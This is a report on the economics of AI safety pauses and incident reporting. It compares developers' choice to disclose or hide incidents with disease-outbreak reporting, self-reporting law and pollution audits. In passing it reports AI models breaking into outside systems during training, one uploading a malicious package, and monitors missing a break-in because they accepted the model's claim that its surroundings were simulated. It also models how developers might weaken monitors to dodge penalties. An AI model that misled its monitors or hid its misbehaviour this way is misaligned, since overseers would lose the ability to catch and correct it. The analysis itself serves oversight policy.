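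The 20% is the weakest assumption. At 10% the middle figure falls to about $256 million, and at 40% it rises to about $1 billion. TechCentral.ie reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter. Most of that revenue was probably not additional, because customers who move to a new model stop paying for the old one, so it is weak evidence for an assumption much higher than 20%. The third assumption could also be wrong in either direction, since engineers may make up some of the lost time or the repairs may take longer than the pause.

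Even the middle figure, a $511 million shortfall, would significantly reduce Anthropic's profit for the quarter. Its adjusted operating margin of 11% implies a profit of about $1.8 billion, and most of the shortfall would come out of that because its infrastructure costs are largely fixed.

Evidence is mixed on whether customers would leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that the company's coding tool is so deeply embedded in its customers' systems that they don't replace it when a rival has a better model. Customers of Vercel, a platform that routes requests among models, look less loyal. Open models, which anyone can download, processed more than half of the text on Vercel in August, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Vercel's customers are probably quicker to leave than most, because they have already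 set themselves up to switch.

The nearest thing to a test came in June, when a US government order, which The Next Web dates to the 12th, took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market until the end of the month. Sales still grew 145% that quarter, but growth fell to 45% in the next. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on stronger competition and on models that users disliked, and the quarterly figures are too coarse to determine whether the shutdown contributed. A two-week delay that leaves the old models available seems most likely to cause a loss between those in the first two rows of the table.

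### The lead over rivals

Executives talk most about losing their lead over rivals. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are also rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of the major Chinese developers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. If a new model would have led the field for four months before a rival passed it, it would lead for only about two and a half months if released six weeks late.

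The faster a developer's rivals progress, the more ground it loses in each week of a pause. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. If Anthropic's rivals have sped up similarly, they make about as much progress in six weeks as they would have made in 12 weeks a year earlier.

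Anthropic had one earlier delay that can serve as a comparison. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. This is his own estimate, and he has reason to make the sacrifice look large. It also leaves out what the company recovered through its other research and delays at competitors. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the following months, which would have given Anthropic back part of any lead it lost.

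### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, according to Nolan, and closed up 15.9%, according to WPXI. This is weak evidence that investors welcome pauses. Index funds had a separate reason to buy, because the index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes that evening. Tech Trenches concedes that it cannot tell how much of the rise came from the announcement. If the October filing described the same delay, investors had also known about most of it for five weeks, and the price when the shares began trading on 19 November would already have reflected the cost.

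Still, a rise of that size suggests that investors did not see six weeks as a serious loss. If they had, their power to object would have been limited. The co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A lower share price could make raising money for computing more expensive, but shareholders could not vote to restart a training run. OpenAI has no listed shares, so its pauses provide no share-price comparison.

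### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Competition also led Anthropic to drop a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that ties safeguards to what its models can do. The pledge was to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. An example of the policy in practice came in February 2025, when safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to release, might help people make biological weapons. He delayed the release for further tests, while rivals were preparing their own models and he was closing a funding round worth billions. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says Amodei called the decision "painful" because of market pressure. The company had to make it without knowing whether the concern was justified or how long the delay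 would last.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Coinlive reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that a unilateral commitment to halt training is meaningless if competitors continue. The reasoning is that the field advances just as fast without the company that stops, and a less careful company may take the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) extends this concern to governments, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

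Critics reply that such a condition makes the promise empty. Under a related pledge, Anthropic would slow down only if every rival did. Tech Trenches wrote that the company would never have to keep that pledge because at least one rival will never slow down. The new policy has a similar weakness. Amodei himself says the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead that counts as significant. Mowshowitz reads the filing as confirmation that, apart from letting in embedded evaluators (independent assessors with access close to an employee's), the company will pace itself only as part of an industry-wide effort. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) rejects the premise that pausing is undesirable. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that an international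 agreement is a serious offer.

The November delay complicates both positions because Anthropic stopped without waiting for a rival to do the same. That is more than its critics expected, and it is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's view that stopping alone achieves nothing. But Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long, and it alone will judge when its safeguards are good enough. A binding pledge would have removed that choice in the cases where stopping is most expensive.

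However, a pledge to halt training automatically whenever a flag is confirmed gives the people who investigate flags more reason to find that nothing is wrong. Letting the company decide case by case removes some of that pressure, but it also removes the public's assurance that the company will stop when it should.

### What a pause can gain

OpenAI's withdrawal of its long-running model is the best-documented case of a pause that offset part of its own cost. OpenAI used the time to build tests from the model's failures and a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When it replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which kept it aligned for longer.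 Customers would presumably pay for that improvement. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but this is the only one of the accounts that connects a pause to a measured result.

Trust is harder to measure. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies became interested in the practice when candidates told them this was their reason. He says a similar effect occurs among customers, though less often. He gives no figures, and not everyone trusts a developer more because it delays for safety. In the weeks around the November announcement, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

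A pause mostly prevents harm to people other than the developer, such as the owner of a website that an agent would have broken into. The developer benefits only to the extent that the harm would have led to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Preventing the theft of model weights benefits the developer directly, because a rival that obtained them would gain the lead that the company spent billions to build. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason for its November delay that a developer may lack when a monitor flags misbehaviour. Investors who accepted a pause to prevent theft may be less forgiving of one that comes with a report of an incident.

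## When does it pay to stay silent?

A developer that cares only about its own finances should report an incident if it is likely enough to come out anyway. If a report would bring a long pause and the penalty for concealment is light, reporting may be cheaper only when the chance of discovery exceeds 80%. Economists have analysed the same decision for governments that find a disease outbreak and for people and companies that break the law. Their results help show what would make silence less attractive to an AI developer.

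### The decision as an inequality

Suppose a developer has confirmed an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Seven quantities determine whether reporting it saves the developer money. The dollar figures here are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of the pause | 300 |
| Lr | Legal cost after reporting | 50 |
| Ls | Legal cost if the developer stays silent and the matter comes out | 100 |
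| F | Penalty for concealment | 1 |
| A | Value of any assistance that a report brings | 0 |
| H | The developer's own expected loss that reporting averts | 10 |
| q | Detection probability, the chance that an unreported incident becomes known anyway | Unknown |

A developer that reports pays for the pause and the legal consequences, less any assistance. A developer that stays silent pays nothing for these unless the matter comes out, but then it pays for the pause, a larger legal bill and the penalty for concealment. It also bears a loss that a report would have averted, such as the cost of a second break-in by the same model. Reporting therefore pays when

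C + Lr − A < q(C + Ls + F) + H

With the invented figures, reporting costs $350 million, and staying silent has an expected cost of $10 million plus $401 million × q, where q is the chance of discovery. Silence is therefore cheaper when q is below about 0.85. A developer that put the chance of discovery at 80%, for example, would expect to lose about $331 million by staying silent.

| Change to the example | Break-even q |
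|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| The pause costs half as much (C = 150) | 0.76 |
| Reporting has no legal cost (Lr = 0) | 0.72 |
| Reporting brings $100 million of assistance (A = 100) | 0.60 |
| Concealment costs $300 million (F = 300) | 0.49 |

Halving the cost of the pause only modestly strengthens the incentive to report, because it also halves the pause cost that a silent developer faces if the matter comes out. Raising the penalty for concealment, F, has a larger effect because it falls only on silence. But the developer discounts F by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is 20%, F would have to be $1.3 billion before reporting paid, and if it is 5%, $6.4 billion.

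The inequality assumes that the pause costs the same whether it follows a report or a later discovery, but a pause after discovery may cost more or less. A regulator that finds out it was deceived may order a pause twice as long, which would lower the break-even to 0.49. Or the behaviour may be discovered two years later, after the developer has retired the model and has nothing left to pause. Silence would then cost at most $111 million, and reporting would never pay.

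C should also include only the part of the pause that the report causes. A developer that would stop the training run anyway to repair the model bears that cost whether or not it reports. If it would have paused for just as long without reporting, C drops out of both sides and the break-even falls to about 0.40. The developers that halted training in 2026 chose to do so themselves, which may help explain why they disclosed as much as they did.

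The probability of detection varies widely between incidents at the same company. It is high for a break-in at another firm and low for a deception inside a closed training run. The same managers, with the same values, could therefore report a break-in but conceal a deception, even if the deception were more worrying.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality treats each incident as if it were the only one. But a developer deals with the same regulators and customers for years, and if they catch it hiding one incident, they may doubt everything it tells them afterwards. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) extends a model of outbreak reporting from a single encounter to an endless series and finds that a country reports its test results more truthfully when the encounters repeat.

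Reputation can also favour silence. The National Research Council's *Incentives for Disease Surveillance, Reporting, and Response* (2009) describes some countries that report outbreaks because they want to be seen as reliable, and others that hide them because they want to be seen as healthy. Officials in India reported a cholera outbreak as gastroenteritis, and Thailand first reported bird flu as avian cholera. OpenAI's decision to class the German wiki episode as misalignment had a similar effect, whatever the reason for it.

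The manager who decides whether to report may also have different incentives from the company. The manager may lose a bonus or a job if a release slips, while the company pays the penalty for concealment, perhaps after the manager has left. The National Research Council notes that government officials may suppress reports of illness when they see a threat to their careers. Managers may even profit from delaying disclosure. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) studied companies that had suffered cyberattacks and found that managers tended to trade on the news before disclosing it when disclosure was largely at their discretion, but were less likely to do so when state law clearly required a report. Developers with listed shares could face the same problem, since their managers often have wide discretion over which incidents to publish.

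Some people would report an incident even at a loss, because they think reporting is right. This matters even if their managers disagree, because an employee who objects to silence may talk to a journalist, which raises the detection probability.

The largest omission is harm to other people, because H counts only the developer's own losses. Suppose a report would also save other companies and the public $400 million by letting them close the same security hole. Adding that amount to H would make reporting worthwhile even if the chance of discovery were zero, but the developer has no financial reason to count it.

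### A model of outbreak reporting

Governments faced this decision long before AI developers did. In November 2002, health authorities in the Chinese province of Guangdong told the health ministry in Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases. The disease was SARS, but China did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until early February 2003 and did not let WHO teams visit the province until early April (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*). In late February, an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, several of whom carried the disease abroad. More than 800 people had died by June, according to *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (Resources, 2009), a general-audience summary of the research.

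Ge (2024) writes that China kept WHO's experts away to avoid possible border restrictions. If so, the attempt failed. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the SARS outbreak, and cites an estimate that it cost the world economy $40 billion. The probability of detection was close to one if the disease kept spreading, but officials in November 2002 could still have hoped that the cluster would die out. They also faced no penalty for concealment, since until 2005 international rules required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

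Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, analysed this decision as a signalling game, in which one player has private information that the others must infer from its actions. The players are a government, its trading partners and WHO. The 2007 version, which describes the moves most fully, runs as follows.

1. The government decides how much to spend on looking for disease.
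2. An outbreak happens or does not. The government sees only a test result, which may be wrong.
3. If the result is positive, the government decides whether to report it.
4. After a report, WHO sends medical assistance and the trading partners impose sanctions, such as import bans, to keep the disease out. They may also impose sanctions on a country that has reported nothing, if they suspect an outbreak.
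5. The outbreak dies out or grows into an epidemic, which is less likely if WHO has helped.

In simplified notation, the government reports a positive result when

S − R < vB

S is the cost of sanctions on a country that reports an outbreak, and R is the cost of sanctions if it does not report. B is the loss that medical assistance would prevent if the outbreak is real, and v is the probability that a positive result is correct. S corresponds roughly to a developer's pause and legal costs, and vB to the assistance and averted losses (A and H). The inequality for developers has no term like R, so it assumes that a silent developer loses nothing until the matter comes out.

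The outbreak model has no penalty for concealment. Malani and Laxminarayan (2006) explain in an early draft that WHO can prove that a country hid an outbreak only after an epidemic has begun. By then the country has suffered so much that a further sanction adds little. A similar limit applies to developers, because a company whose hidden incident ended in catastrophe might already be bankrupt. A $6.4 billion penalty would not deter a company that expected to be unable to pay it.

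Evidence from real disease outbreaks supports the premise that costs deter reporting. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned its food products. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic itself cost. *Concealing Disease*, a study of how quickly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, found that delays came from unwillingness to report as well as inability. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) found that reports of meningitis responded similarly to incentives.

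Malani and Laxminarayan suggest that their analysis also applies to companies that find defects in their products, which is close to the situation of an AI developer. But developers differ from governments in two respects. First, a government that reports an outbreak can expect doctors and medicine, though the National Research Council says this help is often worth several orders of magnitude less than the sanctions cost. A developer can expect even less help. Outside reviewers might find a hole in its monitoring, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI, but nobody is obliged to send them. Second, Malani and Laxminarayan assume that a government cannot affect the chance of an outbreak, whereas a developer can make misbehaviour less likely by training and testing its models more carefully. A rule that reduces what a developer loses by reporting could therefore make it less careful, an effect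 their model cannot capture.

### Suspicion of developers that report nothing

Malani and Laxminarayan found that some sanctions encourage reporting. Suppose, with invented figures, that sanctions cost a country 100 if it reports and 20 if it stays silent, and that reporting brings assistance worth 60 after allowing for the chance that the test is wrong. Reporting adds 80 in sanctions but brings only 60 in assistance, so the government stays silent. If trading partners grow more suspicious and the sanctions on silent countries rise to 50, reporting adds only 50 in sanctions, and the government reports.

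Such sanctions are common. Poultry sales fell by 60% in Bulgaria in 2006 before anyone had found bird flu there, and Vietnam banned poultry imports from 16 countries in 2005. These measures can hurt countries that have no outbreak, and those countries cannot easily prove it because a negative test result is easy to fake. Malani and Laxminarayan propose that WHO offer to audit countries. The safest countries would accept first, to escape suspicion. Trading partners would then become more suspicious of the remaining countries, and the safest of those would want an audit too. Under certain conditions, this would continue until only the riskiest country refused.

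The same reasoning applies to AI developers if customers, insurers or regulators hold silence against a company. In the worked example for developers, suppose every silent developer loses $100 million in business because of suspicion, whether or not anything is discovered later. The break-even detection probability then falls from 0.85 to 0.60, the same drop that $100 million of assistance would produce.

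Suspicion may currently fall on the wrong companies, because a developer that discloses more incidents can look less safe than one that hides them. If customers reason this way, a silent company gains business and R is negative. Customers would need another way to tell a safe developer from a secretive one. An embedded evaluator could provide it, much as a WHO audit would, but only if outsiders knew which developers had refused an evaluator and whether the evaluator was free to report what it found.

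Buyers of AI models also have less reason to act on suspicion than countries that import poultry. An import ban protects a country's own farms and people. A business that stops using a model avoids some risks, but most of the harm from a break-in during training falls on others. A regulator would therefore have to do much of the scrutiny, for example by inspecting companies that report far fewer incidents than their rivals.

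### Better detection can discourage reporting

Malani and Laxminarayan show why governments might report less when tests for disease become more accurate, although health agencies usually assume that such tests help to control epidemics. Trading partners find a positive result from an accurate test more alarming, so they respond to a report with heavier sanctions. They also find a country's silence more reassuring, so they relax the sanctions on countries that report nothing. Both changes strengthen the incentive to stay silent.

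In the invented example, the country that suffered sanctions of 50 while silent had just become willing to report. Suppose a better test raises the value of assistance from 60 to 90, because WHO is less likely to be treating an outbreak that doesn't exist. It also raises sanctions after a report from 100 to 130 and lowers sanctions on silent countries from 50 to 20. Reporting then brings 110 more in sanctions but only 90 in assistance, so the government goes back to hiding its results. With other figures a better test would increase reporting, so Malani and Laxminarayan claim only that better technology may fail to help.

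A country can suffer losses by detecting and reporting a danger, as South Africa did with the Omicron variant of Covid. It reported the variant to WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days the United States, the United Kingdom and EU countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished it for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch health authorities later found the variant in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it had reached the Netherlands before South Africa's report. Because South Africa did report, the case shows the losses that reporting can bring, not a decision to stay silent.

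WHO advised against blanket travel bans, but its advice does not bind governments. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, counted 47 countries that imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's recommendation during the 2009 flu pandemic, and argues that governments use such barriers as political cover. A country that finds an outbreak therefore cannot rely on a moderate response, because other countries cannot credibly promise one (Worsnop 2017, *Provoking Barriers*). An AI developer has the same difficulty estimating how much a report will cost it. Anthropic said that the US order of June 2026 came without detailed written support. Even if a regulator sincerely promises a proportionate response, a minister who wants to look decisive may overrule it.

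Better monitoring inside a developer could discourage reports, as in the outbreak model. A regulator that received a report might wait for more evidence if monitors were wrong half the time, but it would have good reason to order a pause at once if they were right nine times out of ten. However, AI monitoring can also reveal why an incident happened. Detailed records may show that the cause was a faulty set-up, which is quick to fix. A good investigation at a developer can therefore justify a shorter pause, whereas a more accurate test in the outbreak model can only strengthen the case for sanctions after a report. The finding therefore applies mainly where an authority responds to every confirmed incident with the same long pause.

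It also applies only to tools the developer controls. If a cloud provider or a tester gets better at spotting misbehaving agents, detection becomes more likely and silence becomes less attractive.

### Rumours and outside researchers

WHO also learns of outbreaks from news stories, leaks and rumours. Malani and Laxminarayan found that this informal surveillance is less likely than better testing to discourage reporting, although officials had criticised it for producing many false positives. A rumour of an outbreak leads trading partners to impose sanctions before the government reports anything. The government then has less to lose by confirming the outbreak, and only a confirmed report brings medical assistance. Their 2006 draft suggests that inaccurate rumours could also be useful, because false suspicion gives a healthy country a reason to let auditors in. Better rumours could raise or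 lower the amount a country spends on its own surveillance.

Some evidence comes from a rule change after SARS that gave WHO the authority to publicise information about an outbreak without waiting for the country concerned to confirm it. Ge (2022) finds that countries that might have been reluctant to disclose outbreaks before the reform now do so more often, because they expect restrictions to follow anyway if WHO announces the outbreak. WHO did not need the power to fine countries to bring about this change.

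This finding transfers best to AI. Outsiders revealed several of the 2026 incidents, and a developer whose agents use the open internet now has to consider that someone may be searching for them. If such searches raised the detection probability in the worked example from 50% to 90%, the expected cost of silence would rise from about $211 million to $371 million, and reporting, at $350 million, would become cheaper. This does not apply to misbehaviour that stays inside a developer's own systems.

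One disclosure may also prompt others. Authorities in Indonesia had unofficially detected bird flu in August 2003, but the government did not declare it until 25 January 2004. Vietnam, Laos, Thailand and Cambodia all declared outbreaks in the 17 days before that. The National Research Council considers it very unlikely that the disease spread on this schedule, and blames the delays partly on poor laboratories and partly on political pressure. Once Vietnam had reported, its neighbours could expect buyers to avoid their poultry anyway, so they probably lost less by admitting an outbreak. AI disclosures also clustered after OpenAI's announcement of July 2026, though Anthropic's came from a new search, not from having less to lose by disclosing.

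### A discount for those who report themselves

Another remedy, used in law enforcement, is to charge offenders less if they come forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a government can do this without encouraging more offences. Suppose the fine for a chemical spill is $100,000 and inspectors catch one spill in five. A company that stays silent about a spill pays $20,000 on average. If the government charges $19,900 to any company that reports its own spill, reporting becomes slightly cheaper than silence. A company deciding how carefully to store its chemicals still expects a spill to cost almost $20,000, so the fine deters it about as well as before.

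In general, an offender reports when the charge for reporting, r, is no more than ps, where p is the probability that an inspection catches the offender and s is the fine if it does. Setting r equal to ps leaves deterrence unchanged. The government saves money because it need not inspect those who report. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, since they pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger fine.

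The right reduction in penalty for reporting depends on how likely the authorities were to find out anyway. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a person who confesses should receive a large reduction if the police have little evidence and a small one if they already have a strong case. On this principle, OpenAI would have received a small reduction for admitting its role in the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public, and Anthropic a much larger one for reporting break-ins that two of its three victims had not noticed.

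Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often too small to make reporting worthwhile. They add that some offenders underestimate the chance of being caught, some do not realise they have broken a rule, and some know their offence is unusually hard to detect. The last group probably includes a developer whose model misbehaved only inside its own training environment.

The remedy is much weaker when the main cost of reporting is a pause. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the government can set the fine for confessing as low as zero, and the offender who confesses faces no other consequence. An AI developer that reports may also have to pause. In the invented example, with a detection probability of 20%, silence costs the developer about $90 million on average, while the pause alone costs $300 million. Reporting would therefore cost about $210 million more than silence even if the government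 waived every legal consequence, so it would be worthwhile only if someone paid the developer to report. Kaplow and Shavell exclude such rewards from their main analysis, though they note that allowing them might improve the outcome further.

The government could instead raise the penalty for concealment. Even if reporting carried no legal cost, the penalty in this example would have to be about $1.05 billion. A large developer might be able to pay that, but the required penalty grows quickly as the chance of discovery falls.

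A regulator might also try to shorten the pause for developers that report. Suppose the $300 million is the cost of a ten-week pause. To make reporting cost no more than silence, the regulator would have to let a developer that reports resume after three weeks. If the repairs take ten weeks, the model would return to training or use with seven weeks of repairs unfinished. Reducing a fine puts no one in danger, but shortening a pause is safe only if the pause was longer than the repairs required.

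## Do false alarms make developers look less and report less?

False alarms probably discourage monitoring and reporting when each one is expensive, although nobody appears to have measured the effect at an AI developer. Serious misbehaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise many more false flags than true ones. If every flag could bring a pause or a fine, a developer would save money by monitoring less. Economists have worked out how this happens with pollution audits, and Dutch researchers have asked farmers and vets why they hesitate to report a suspected disease.

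### Why most flags are false

In this invented example, a developer runs a model a million times, and the model seriously misbehaves in 10 runs. A monitor catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs. Investigators check every flag. They recognise 90% of the real cases that reach them and mistake 1% of the false alarms for real cases.

| Stage | Real cases | False alarms | Chance that a flag is real |
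|---|---|---|---|
| After the monitor | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the investigators' check | About 8 | About 10 | 45% |

The monitor classifies 99.9% of runs correctly, but fewer than one in 100 of its flags identifies a real case. The investigators' check removes nearly all the false alarms, but by then about two of the ten real cases have been missed.

If the million runs took a month, the monitor would raise a flag about every 43 minutes, so a developer that halted all training for a day after each flag would never resume training.

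The calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the investigators', but the same evidence can mislead both. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact on break-ins by its own models. The monitors missed Mythos 5's break-in because they accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. Human investigators can make the same mistake. Anthropic later wrote that its first account of the break-ins had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

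### What developers have published

Delaney and colleagues ask for false-alarm rates, but no developer appears to have published the share of its flags that turned out to be real. Two sets of figures come close to measuring that share.

After finding its fourth break-in, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan ruled out 98% of them, but the remaining 9.2 million were still far more than people could read. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, rather than misbehaviour, so four in 9.2 million is not a meaningful rate of true flags.

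OpenAI's figures come from a monitor for the coding agents that its staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest. Staff who were testing the system triggered many of the alerts. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice. Fewer than one session in 10,000 produced an alert, a much lower rate than in the invented example. The published figures don't show whether the monitor raises few false alarms or OpenAI set it to ignore doubtful cases.

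### When a pause is worth its cost

A simple rule for pausing compares the expected benefit with the cost. Pause when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the flag is real, L is the loss that the pause would avert and C is the cost of the pause. Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold: pause when p is greater than C/L.

A developer and a regulator can apply this rule to the same flag and reach different decisions. Suppose a pause costs $20 million, and a real incident would cost the developer $40 million and everyone else $960 million. A developer that counts only its own losses would pause if p exceeded 50%, while a regulator that counts all losses would pause if p exceeded 2%. Neither would pause based on the monitor's flag alone, when p is 0.9%. After the investigators' check, when p is 45%, the regulator would pause and the developer would not.

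The developer and the regulator may also disagree about C. If customers move to a rival during the pause, the rival gains the money the developer loses, so a regulator might count little of it as a cost. But the regulator should count the harm to people who have to wait for a useful model, which affects the developer only through lost sales. Officials may also consider their own careers, since the public is more likely to blame a regulator for a disaster than for an unnecessary pause.

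The rule also covers only two options, pausing now and never pausing. If a check takes an hour and little can go wrong in that hour, the developer should check first. But an hour can be too long. The malicious software package that Mythos 5 uploaded during its test stayed public for about an hour, and Anthropic found that 15 outside systems had run it.

### How penalties discourage looking

During a costly environmental review of its Colorado brewery, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department then sought more than $1 million in fines, based on what Coors had disclosed. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, write that the department would never have known of the violations without the company's investigation. They use the case to introduce the general problem that a company auditing itself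 helps the regulator build a case against it.

In their model, a company does not know what harm its plant causes until it pays for an audit. It then decides whether to repair the problem. The audit creates documents and makes employees aware of the problem, so the regulator becomes more likely to discover anything the company does not repair.

Suppose the harm is $100,000, an audit costs $10,000 and the repair costs $70,000. Auditing and repairing would leave society $20,000 better off. The regulator discovers an unrepaired harm 30% of the time if the company has audited and 15% if it has not. The regulator sets the fine at $333,000 so that a company that knows about the harm and leaves it unrepaired expects to pay 30% of that, or about $100,000, which matches the harm. But a company that does not audit expects to pay only 15% of the fine, or about $50,000. That is less than the $80,000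 it would spend on auditing and repairing, so it does not audit.

With a single possible harm that is worth repairing, the company audits only when

i + c < p₀F

where i is the cost of the audit, c is the cost of the repair, F is the fine and p₀ is the chance of discovery without an audit. Society would want the audit whenever i + c is less than the harm, h. The regulator has set F so that p₁F = h, where p₁ is the higher chance of discovery after an audit. Since p₀ is lower than p₁, p₀F is less than h, and the company skips some worthwhile audits.

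Problems that are too expensive to repair make this worse. If the repair in the example cost $150,000, society would be better off accepting the harm. A company that audited would gain nothing from the knowledge and would raise its expected fine from $50,000 to $100,000.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to make the fine depend on whether the company looked. A regulator often can't observe that directly, so they propose three substitutes. The table applies all four rules to the $100,000 harm.

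| What the fine depends on | Fine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company audited | $333,000 if it did, $667,000 if not | The regulator may not know |
| How the regulator found the harm | $133,000 if an internal document revealed it, $800,000 if not | The regulator must estimate how audits change the way it finds harms |
| Whether the company disclosed the harm | $100,000 if it did, $667,000 if not | Companies may disclose small harms to divert attention from large ones |
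| Whether the company would have repaired the harm had it known | $333,000, plus a surcharge if so | The regulator must know what repairs cost |

The rule about internal documents works because audits produce documents. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's example, documents lead to 70% of the discoveries at companies that audited and 20% at companies that did not. The expected fine is then $100,000 in both cases, so an audit no longer increases it. (Their article prints the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums work only with four-thirds.)

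This rule could suit AI developers. A regulator could be lenient about an incident it found in a developer's own investigation files, and severe about one that a victim reported and the developer's monitors never covered. The surcharge for ignorance also fits some AI cases. For example, the open internet connection behind Anthropic's break-ins would have been easy to close if anyone had known about it.

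Pfaff and Sanchirico note that US criminal policy on pollution punishes a company more if it knew about a harm and failed to act. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer whose monitor raised 1,000 flags that nobody read could be worse off than a developer with no monitor.

Their model has no false alarms, because an audit always reveals the truth. With false alarms, a developer can also look less by making its monitor less sensitive. Suppose that doing this to the monitor in the earlier example would cut false flags from 1,000 to 100 and true flags from 9 to 6. If each flag costs the developer $20,000 to investigate, the change would save it about $18 million. But the three extra missed cases would cost it $40 million each, or $120 million in total, so it keeps the more sensitive setting. If a rule imposed a $1 million cost on every flag, the change would save about $900 million, and the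 developer would choose the less sensitive setting. Society would be worse off, because the three missed cases would do $3 billion of damage in total.

### Swine fever and the fear of a false alarm

Pig farmers face a similar decision about classical swine fever, a contagious disease whose early signs can resemble those of other illnesses. In *A socio-psychological investigation into limitations and incentives concerning reporting a clinically suspect situation* (2010), Elbers, Gorgievski and colleagues asked why Dutch farmers and vets did not always report their suspicions. They held focus groups with officials, vets' representatives and pig farmers' unions, interviewed a small number of farmers and vets to check the results, then sent out a questionnaire.

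The same six reasons came up in every group:

- poor knowledge of the early signs
- guilt, shame and prejudice
- dislike of the control measures
- dissatisfaction with what happens after a report
- distrust of government bodies
- uncertainty about opaque procedures

Better training in recognising the disease would address only the first of these. The others concern how people and authorities treat someone who reports.

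Elbers, Gorgievski-Duijvesteijn and colleagues (2010), in *To report or not to report*, used the same approach for bird flu and published figures on false alarms.

| Answer | Poultry farmers | Vets |
|---|---|---|
| Would want at least 90% certainty before reporting | 27% | 7% |
| Would wait a few days if they thought there was a small chance of bird flu | 39% | 54% |
| Expect a false alarm to hurt the farm's finances | 47% | 49% |
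| Expect a false alarm to damage the farm's image | 44% | 13% |

Only 33 farmers answered the survey, fewer than 5% of those in the union, so their percentages are rough. The 334 vets are a better sample. About a fifth of each group thought raising a false alarm was worse than missing a real case. An AI developer that wanted 90% certainty before reporting would still not report a flag with a 45% chance of being real.

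Even a false alarm is hard to keep private on a Dutch farm. Officials park outside and walk in wearing white suits and carrying red suitcases, and the land is flat enough for neighbours to see them. Some farmers admitted selling suspect animals to the slaughterhouse. Others accused colleagues of waiting several days to report so they could complete deliveries before the authorities isolated the farm.

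### Testing without closing the farm

Dutch poultry farmers could once get a laboratory test for bird flu only after reporting a suspicion, which could mean isolation until the result arrived. Elbers and colleagues recommended separating the test from the report. The authorities had already tried this for swine fever in April 2006, after outbreaks in Germany near the Dutch border. If pigs had vague symptoms or were receiving antibiotics, a vet could send blood directly to the national laboratory, and the authorities did not visit or quarantine the farm.

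*Toepassing van uitsluitdiagnostiek voor klassieke varkenspest bij a-specifieke klinische problemen op varkensbedrijven*, by Elbers, Gorgievski-Duijvesteijn and colleagues, reports on a survey of people who used a test to rule out classical swine fever. In nine weeks, 156 farmers sent samples, and all the samples were negative. Among those who answered the survey, 72% of farmers and 86% of vets said they would use such a test sooner than approach the authorities.

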